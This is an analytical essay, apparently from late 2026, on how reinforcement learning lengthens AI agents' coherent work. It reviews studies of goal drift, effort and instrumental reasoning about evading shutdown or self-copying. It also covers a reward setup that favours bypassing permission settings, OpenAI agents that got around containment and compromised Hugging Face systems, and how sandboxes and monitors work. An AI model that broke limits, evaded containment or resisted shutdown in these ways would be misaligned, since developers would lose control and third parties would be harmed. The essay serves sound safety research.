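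A better way of giving partial credit is a more plausible source of another jump in coherence than longer tasks alone. But this version needs a worked solution for every training problem and assumes that progress is never lost. Maths meets both conditions, but most long projects don't. A lemma stays proved, whereas an agent working on real files can destroy something it needs later, and avoiding such damage is a large part of staying on course.

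*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2026 ICML paper, isolated the effect of task length. The researchers built sets of tasks that had the same rules and required the same kind of reasoning, but differed in how many actions a solution took. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. Letting the agent use higher-level actions that each bundle several steps helped, as did splitting the goal into subgoals. Both changes reduce the number of decisions between the start and the reward, and both gave better results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

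Agents trained on the shortened tasks also often handled longer versions without further training. Another jump, to agents that can do week-long tasks, may therefore not require training on tasks that long. It is unclear how far this effect extends. The longer versions had the same rules as the short ones, whereas a week-long software project involves work that rarely comes up in an hour, such as changing an early design decision. The model trained on maths chains of up to five problems rarely solved chains of eight.

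### How much a single bit is worth

Even at the ideal difficulty, a success-or-failure reward carries little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This peaks at 1 bit when p is 50%. It falls to 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, because an expected failure provides very little information.

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model gains per token in reinforcement learning and in pretraining. Ord estimates that for most of pretraining, each new token gives the model about 3 bits it couldn't have predicted. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, so training on such problems yields less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks at o3's horizon of about an hour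 and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million output tokens or more, which would yield less than 1 bit per million tokens. By the same reasoning, tasks at a forty-hour horizon might yield 1 bit per 27 million tokens.

Ord acknowledged several weaknesses in the argument. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn far less than the limit in pretraining too. Partial credit can raise the limit, as in Fu and colleagues' method, although even thirty pass-or-fail checkpoints would provide at most 30 bits. The most serious objection is that bits differ in value, since much of the information in pretraining text concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, while the one bit at the end of a task shows whether the agent did its job.

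The low information rate therefore doesn't prove that reinforcement learning teaches little, and the results on maths and coding suggest otherwise. Ord's explanation is that the method builds deep skill in narrow areas. DeepMind trained agents that far surpassed people at Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers didn't specifically target, so Ord predicted that as developers shifted to reinforcement learning, new models would have fewer unexpected abilities outside the areas they were trained on.

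METR's results on judgement tasks fit that prediction, since models lag on work that is hard to score. OpenAI's figures fit it less well, because they show improvement on a broad mix of research jobs. That could mean the training generalises, but OpenAI may also have trained its models on that kind of work.

Ord separately estimated that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. This follows if scores rise linearly with the logarithm of each, but half as steeply for training. By this estimate, a developer that had already multiplied its reinforcement learning by 100 would have gained only as much as users could get from 10 times as much inference compute.

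An estimate like this assumes a fixed training recipe. If researchers find a better algorithm or better tasks, the same compute produces a larger gain, and the old curve no longer predicts the next model's performance. The estimate also treats training and thinking as substitutes, although in the experiments with summaries, training made longer thinking more useful.

### The slowdown that hadn't come by November

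Similar worries about cost were behind the early-2026 forecast that progress would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Under that forecast, time horizons would go back to doubling every seven months by 2027, but two years of faster growth would still leave them about ten times as long as the old trend would have. By November the slowdown hadn't appeared in METR's data.

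Reinforcement learning may not have reached its limit yet. Only the developers know what share of their compute goes to it. METR's investigators saw similar figures when they reviewed Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, who quotes a list that includes training compute in each domain. But Anthropic redacted much of what they found, so outsiders can't check whether the forecast's premise has come true.

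Better methods could also have postponed the limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. He added that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. If Anthropic is typical of the industry, the forecast put too much weight on how fast companies could increase their compute.

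Kaplan's statement doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because algorithmic progress includes cleaner pretraining data and better ways of assigning credit as well as the change from predicting text to training on whole tasks.

A pause in training at OpenAI came close to being a natural experiment on whether reinforcement learning drives progress. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. Its reinforcement-learning compute fell sharply, and it paused that training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. If reinforcement learning drives progress, the pause should have slowed it, but by too little for METR to detect. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, two weeks without any progress would leave horizons only about 9% shorter. Further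 restrictions on OpenAI's Astra model followed in August, but its researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models within a week.

### Agents that speed up research

The remaining explanation is that AI agents had begun to speed up the research. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, and judged that AI was mostly responsible.

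Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping other developers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them.

Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, calculated what it would imply for the researchers. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms alone have to supply the extra speed. Let s be the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms. To double the overall pace, algorithmic progress has to become faster by a factor of

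(1 + s) / s

The factor is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. These match Cotra's range of roughly 2.5 to 3, which Cotra widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of the 2-to-3 factor, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settled on a speed-up of around 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

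Kaplan's statement would lower this figure somewhat, because s is well above one half if algorithms dominated progress. With s at 80%, the factor is 2.25, and the effect is still very large: researchers would need to work about five times as fast, before any allowance for harder ideas.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a more direct but much smaller measurement. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training script. People using Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-times speed-up. Four successive improvements of that size would multiply to about ten, so a large total isn't absurd. But this was a pilot with a single, automatically scored task, the kind of work on which agents do best.

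Other evidence points to smaller effects. Agents fail on about half of the two-to-four-hour jobs OpenAI's researchers give them, so it isn't obvious that they would make anyone ten times as fast, although failed attempts waste little time if someone can spot them quickly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answered "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. That answer doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because full automation requires much more than a large speed-up does.

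The early-2026 forecast included this possibility, but at a later date. Its author guessed that AI would roughly double the speed of companies' internal research in early 2028, when horizons might have reached six months. If METR is right, Anthropic reached about that speed-up in 2026, when the leading public horizon was about a week. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

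AI-assisted research could be hiding the predicted slowdown, if it is making up for shrinking gains from reinforcement learning.

Mowshowitz grants that someone who looks only at public models could see a step change at Claude Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after it. That reading no longer works once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Progress then appears to have sped up to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. So at least one apparent jump seems to come from which models Anthropic released and when.

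## Whether longer competent work is steadier pursuit of a goal, and what that means for risk

An agent can finish a week-long software job without holding steadily to a goal. It might just read the latest error message, fix the error and run the tests again, until the program works after a few hundred rounds. The test results keep directing it to what still needs fixing. On a job without tests, or with an email in its inbox suggesting different work, the same agent might start doing something else. METR's time horizons don't distinguish this agent from one that would have kept to the job without such help, because both finish.

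The ability to stay on course unaided matters more for risk. An agent that drifts off task whenever nobody corrects it will probably fail at a harmful plan as readily as at a useful one. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models represent goals internally, distinguishes maintaining a goal while carrying it out from pursuing it past obstacles. The models it tested did not consistently pursue goals past obstacles, although larger ones might.

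### Pressure to change course

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents a goal and then tried to talk them out of it. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio under instructions such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held. News stories and emails then pushed it towards profit, without ever ordering it to change its goal. The drift score is

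drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ is the share of available money that the agent invested in line with its goal, measured in a baseline run without pressure (b) and in the test run (e). If the share falls from 80% to 60%, drift is 0.2.

None of the four models was a reasoning model. When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agents to ignore everything else removed most of the drift.

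In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens, although it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. So a model could be quite steady without writing a long chain of thought first. But some observers suspect that Anthropic had already begun training on checked answers with this model, so the result doesn't show what pretraining can do alone.

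The length of the text didn't seem to cause the drift. Most models drifted much less when Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long run of one repeated token. Drift rose when they filled the history with meaningless replies from the agent itself. They consider this only suggestive, but it resembles the earlier finding that models copy their own mistakes when adding up a running total.

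*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. But when the newer models took over a portfolio that GPT-4o mini had been mismanaging for 30 rounds, several continued the mismanagement. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Others often identified the right goal but still failed to sell the wrong stocks.

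Menon and colleagues tested two of the models both with and without thinking. In one test, they rewrote the agent's instructions after 15 rounds, changing the goal from profit to emissions. Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit with thinking off, but was good at switching with thinking on. This is close to the comparison that matters here, although it measures the effect of thinking and not of training, since users can turn thinking on or off in the same model. Thinking made a similar difference in the running-total experiment. However, it didn't help Sonnet 4.5 in a test where the model took over from GPT-4o mini after a change of goal.

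Thirty rounds of share trading is also a short task by current standards. Arike and colleagues had already advised against using their test to compare future models, because it was too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Effort in the middle of a larger job

An agent can also keep the right goal and not try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how much of its ability a model uses when that ability is only one part of a task:

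goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is what the model would achieve if it fully used the skills it shows on each part separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using a noisy ruler. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so a random pair averages 15 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 17 cm but averages only 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

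All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but didn't. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had received reasoning training and Gemini 2.0 Flash wasn't a reasoning model, so we can learn little about reinforcement learning from this result. Everitt and colleagues also tried dedicated thinking models, but excluded them because the models often invented the environment's replies, as DeepSeek-R1 had done in METR's tests.

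Training a small model on chained maths problems narrowed a similar gap between its skill on single problems and its results on whole chains. Whole-task training may therefore raise goal-directedness in this sense, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model learned to try harder or to keep better track of its results. Models may also score low on the tower task because developers often train them to be brief, and most users wouldn't want a toy block measured twenty times.

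*Push Your Agent* (2026) tests effort more directly by checking whether an agent continues until it has completed a stated number of items. Even the stronger commercial agents had trouble when the number was high.

A model can also put effort into something that doesn't help it reach its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B could move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed but the key was left in place, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

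The model had presumably learned that keys are useful and sometimes acted on this when they weren't. Someone who saw only the detours might conclude that the model wanted keys, although a habit explains them just as well. The experiment used one model and didn't compare it with an untrained version.

### Random errors and consistent ones

If an agent fails because it is steadily pursuing the wrong goal, it should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to split errors into a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

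error = bias² + variance

Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance as a share of the total error. A single software test shows how it works. Suppose a model writes the same program many times and its code passes the test with probability p. Perfect performance is 1 and the model's average is p, so

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

These add up to 1 − p, the failure rate. Suppose two models each pass half of all tests. The first always passes the same half, so its errors are entirely consistent and its error-incoherence is 0. The second passes each test half the time, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

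Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. On science questions and real software bugs, the share of error that was random rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, which explains some of this. But when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, errors in the long attempts were much more random, even though accuracy was similar.

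A larger thinking budget, by contrast, slightly lowered the random share for every model except Sonnet 4, so length itself may not be the cause. Confusion may cause both the longer attempts and the random answers. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which failed agents contradicted themselves in 0.43% of their least elaborate explanations and 1.89% of their most elaborate. The correlation was only 0.04, so elaborate reasoning is a very poor warning sign in any individual case.

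*The Hot Mess of AI* doesn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, because all of its main models had already received it. A toy experiment in the paper provides indirect evidence. The team trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their consistent error fell faster than their random error, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to stay on the path. But the networks learned by copying correct steps, which gave them no practice at recovering from their own errors. Agents that Zhu and colleagues trained on whole tasks recovered better after an error than their base models did, so such training may partly repair the weakness seen in the toy networks.

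Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will probably fail more like an industrial accident than like a determined opponent. This is somewhat reassuring, but their measure of consistency doesn't track goals closely enough to support the conclusion. A model that lacks a fact gives the same wrong answer every time, so its error counts as consistent even though it has no wrong goal. An agent could also pursue a bad goal on every run but succeed only on some, and its results would look random.

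The two kinds of failure also call for different defences. If one run in a hundred fails at random, a second run will usually expose it. A second run doesn't help when a model always fails in a certain situation, because every copy makes the same error. Averaging answers from o4-mini shrank the random part of the error in proportion to the number of answers but left the consistent part unchanged.

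Hägele and colleagues also qualify their conclusion by distinguishing two sources of consistent error: a model can depart from its training objective, or the objective can differ from what people wanted. Better models should reduce the first, along with random error, but they will not reduce the second. If developers reward the wrong thing, the researchers expect that mistake to eventually account for most of the error.

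### From persistence to danger

Outcome-based reinforcement learning is open to that mistake because it rewards a result however the agent reached it. Obstacles include bugs and failed searches, but also permission settings, time limits and instructions to stop. An agent that gets past more obstacles earns more reward, and a plain success-or-failure score doesn't distinguish the obstacles the agent should overcome from those it should respect.

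Under GRPO, the incentive to break rules is strongest on tasks the agent can rarely finish by permitted means. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a hard task, and the only one that succeeds does so by bypassing a permission setting. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven, which respected the setting, get −0.38 each. If five of those seven had also succeeded, the rule-breaking attempt would get only +0.58, the same as each of them. A developer can remove the incentive by failing every attempt that breaks a rule, provided the grader detects the violation.

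The argument then adds two older ideas. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that some of the same means are useful for very different goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the standard example of self-preservation: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Resources, information and open options are also useful for most goals, so a persistent agent has some reason to seek them whatever its goal is.

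The other idea is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that earns reward in training but leads to unintended behaviour in other settings. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this in mazes, where agents learn to seek objects of a particular colour and shape. An agent rewarded for reaching red triangles might have learned to seek anything red, but its behaviour wouldn't show this until it encountered a red object of another shape. Together, these ideas describe an agent that pursues an unintended goal despite obstacles and treats human control as one of them.

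Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the argument's best-known proponents. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites their 2025 work for the related hypothesis that AI agents protect themselves by default, and notes that such theories mainly concern reinforcement learning agents.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, checked whether such reasoning becomes more common as training proceeds. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers published versions from many points in training. They gave each version the same 76 prompts on subjects such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second model judged whether each answer expressed such reasoning.

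| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from demonstrations | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After learning from preferences | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Most of the early rise happened before reinforcement learning began. The first 200 steps of reinforcement learning added six answers out of 76, which could be noise. The later fall, from 35 answers to 9, is far too large to be chance. On this test, instrumental reasoning fell with more reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the argument predicts. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family also ended lower, at 22.4% compared with 35.5% at the start.

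The size of the fall is open to doubt. Alparslan and colleagues cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, so if the later versions think for longer, the judge would have seen less of what they finally decided. A second judge disagreed with the first on 45% of answers at the peak. The rewards came from checked answers to problems in areas such as maths and coding, so the model may have had little practice at getting past obstacles over hundreds of actions.

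Even a perfect version of this test would measure only what a model writes. Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge that a positive score doesn't show that the model has a corresponding internal goal, and that a low score doesn't rule one out.

### Whether persistence ends with the task

The main reply to the argument is that agents learn to persist only within an assigned task. In training, an agent works on a task and gets a score, then starts a new episode with a different task. Still pursuing the old goal would earn nothing and would often lower the new score. The best policy is therefore to take whatever goal the prompt gives, pursue it hard and drop it when the episode ends.

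Some of the drift experiments support this. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the goal halfway through, the GPT and Gemini models took up the new one at once. The same models had resisted pressure to abandon the old goal, so they could hold firmly to a goal and still give it up when their instructions changed.

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" when agents were partway through simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping. The agents could ask what the task was, but GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 81% of the household cases, 37% of the science cases and 95% of the shopping cases. Whether it did so depended heavily on the situation. In the household cases, it acted 99.7% of the time if the scene suggested an obvious next move, such as putting down an object it was carrying,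 and 28.9% of the time if it still had a choice to make.

They then replaced the task with one that made the agent's next planned action wrong. Models became more likely to take the old action anyway as they trained on demonstrations. In one case, a model correctly restated that the phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. A small Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning rather than on demonstrations also repeated old actions more often after training than before.

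So behaviour can outlast the task, contrary to the simplest form of the reply. But the argument from danger needs a persistent goal, and the model was following a familiar sequence of actions rather than trying to get phones into drawers. In a different kitchen, it would follow a different sequence. The finding suggests the model is less reliable, but it is mildly reassuring about hidden goals, since an agent that acts on local cues is unlikely to pursue a long-term plan. Training can also reduce the problem. When Liu and colleagues added a penalty for ignoring changes in the task, the average success of an 8-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar tasks rose from 42.5% to 47.6%.

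A bigger weakness in the reply is that a task can now last a week, so an agent that drops its goal when the task ends can still do a lot of damage before then. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI company nobody had told them to target. This is good evidence that persistence within a task can lead agents to break limits people set. It's weak evidence of lasting goals, because the assigned task was about hacking, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the tests, and the models may have broken out simply to score well.

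A model with a lasting goal would have to pursue the same aim across unrelated tasks, even when this lowered its score on each, and keep pursuing it after being told to stop. The drift and goal-directedness tests instead measure how well a model keeps to a goal given in the prompt. Arike et al. and Everitt et al. both name goals acquired in training as a subject for later work.

Steadiness has risks as well as benefits. Menon and colleagues point out that agents' tendency to drift from their goals currently limits the harm from deception and manipulation, since a scheme that takes days needs an agent that can stick to it. Every improvement in coherence removes some of that accidental protection, whether or not the training also creates bad goals.

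### How much warning a sudden gain would leave

A developer's safeguards rest on tests of earlier models, and how soon those tests go out of date depends on whether capability grows gradually or jumps. Suppose a developer tests its agents every three months and builds safeguards to handle twice the time horizon of the last agent tested. If horizons double every seven months, they grow 1.35-fold between tests. If they double every 3.6 months, they grow 1.8-fold, still just within the margin. But a fivefold jump from a single training run, which is possible under the compounding formula if agents get much better at repairing errors, would far exceed what the safeguards were built to handle.

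Developers still get warning if the trend is fast but smooth. Lengthening the horizon from one working week to four takes two doublings, which is 14 months at the old pace and about seven at the recent one. Meanwhile, developers can study the mistakes of weaker agents, which are smaller versions of the mistakes stronger agents will make. With a sudden jump, they would lose much of that time.

The existing tests of how well models stick to a goal would be poor at detecting a sudden improvement. Newer models already show almost no drift on the original drift test, and an agent twice as steady would score the same. Tests that give an agent someone else's mistakes or change its task midway still show differences between models, so they could detect some further improvement.

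Testing only finished models can also miss changes within a run. Anyone who tested OLMo-3-7B-Think only before and after reinforcement learning would have seen a fall in instrumental reasoning and missed the much higher rate along the way. A gain that builds gradually over thousands of training steps will also look sudden to anyone who sees only the first and last versions. The published training curves for small agents climb steadily, but outsiders will get no warning from a steady climb if a developer shows them nothing until the run is over.

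A sudden gain would appear first inside a company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that results in mid-2023 first made the company confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. The public saw o1-preview more than a year later. OpenAI did not have o1 for all of that time, since the early results were only a promising method. But at the recent pace, horizons grow about fifteenfold in 14 months, so a delay of that length would now hide a much larger gain.

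Checks before public release come too late for agents that can already do harm during training or internal testing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls that an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

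OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's life, from research through internal use to release. For internal use, it emphasises testing the model's alignment and monitoring its behaviour closely. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, which are environments meant to isolate them from other systems. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, says that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, automatically halts the work if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

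These measures suit a gradual gain better than a jump. Containment works on any agent too weak to break it, and monitoring works if somebody recognises what the agent is doing, so both depend on a guess about how capable the next model will be. That guess can be good enough to act on. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. But OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, so part of its warning came from a containment failure that had already happened.

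Outsiders are beginning to see this stage too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, says that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These independent researchers could notice a jump before release. The arrangement sets periods for publication and disclosure, so the public might still hear about it later than they do.
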